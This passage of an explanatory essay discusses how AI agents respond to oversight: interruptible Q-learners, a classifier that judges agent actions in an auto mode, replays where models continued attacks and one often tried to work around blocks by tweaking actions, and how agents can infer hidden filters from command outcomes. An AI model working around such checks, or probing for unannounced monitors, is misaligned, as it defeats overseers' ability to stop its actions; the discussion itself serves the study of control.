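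This is the same dilemma as choosing between agents that know their effects and agents that do not. The paper suggests a partial solution similar to the middle position. A designer can present some kinds of interference to the learner as part of the world, so that it takes them into account, and leave others as changes to its actions, which it ignores. A Q-learning agent could then learn to avoid the whisky and still leave its off switch alone. But the designer has to be able to tell the two kinds apart in advance, and the method works only when the interference depends on the action chosen rather than, for example, on a supervisor's study of the whole policy.

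These were simple learners in tiny worlds. Unlike them, a language model can read that the harness blocked its command and change course at once, without further training. It also has a reason to do so, because ignoring an override usually leads to worse choices, as Kenton and colleagues showed.

Anthropic gives agents this information on purpose. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second program judges each proposed action that no rule already allows. If it blocks an action, the agent sees why and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user. Anthropic replayed parts of the 2026 incidents from points where this program would have intervened. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, though it went on gathering information. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a block. Mythos 5 often tried to work around the block by making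 a simple change to the action, and the program often blocked that too. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these replays.

Knowing about a check can also make a well-meaning agent less careful. Suppose a filter stops nine in ten deletions of a live target and never stops deletion of a copy. In the clean-up example, the expected loss from a live target falls from $200,000 to $20,000. The agent can now justify running the command if the chance of a live target is below 1 in 41, instead of 1 in 401. That calculation is correct if the filter is that good. But if the agent has overestimated the filter, or the filter's designers assumed the agent would be careful, the command may get through because neither the agent nor the designers took enough care.

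An agent can learn about checks that nobody has mentioned. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a filter checks its commands, and that such a filter would block one in ten of its ordinary ones. If 20 ordinary commands in a row run normally, its estimate of the chance that there is no filter should rise to 89%. A developer could prevent some of this learning by disguising a blocked command as a network error. The agent would then learn less about its oversight, but it would also be wrong about why the command failed and would probably send it again.
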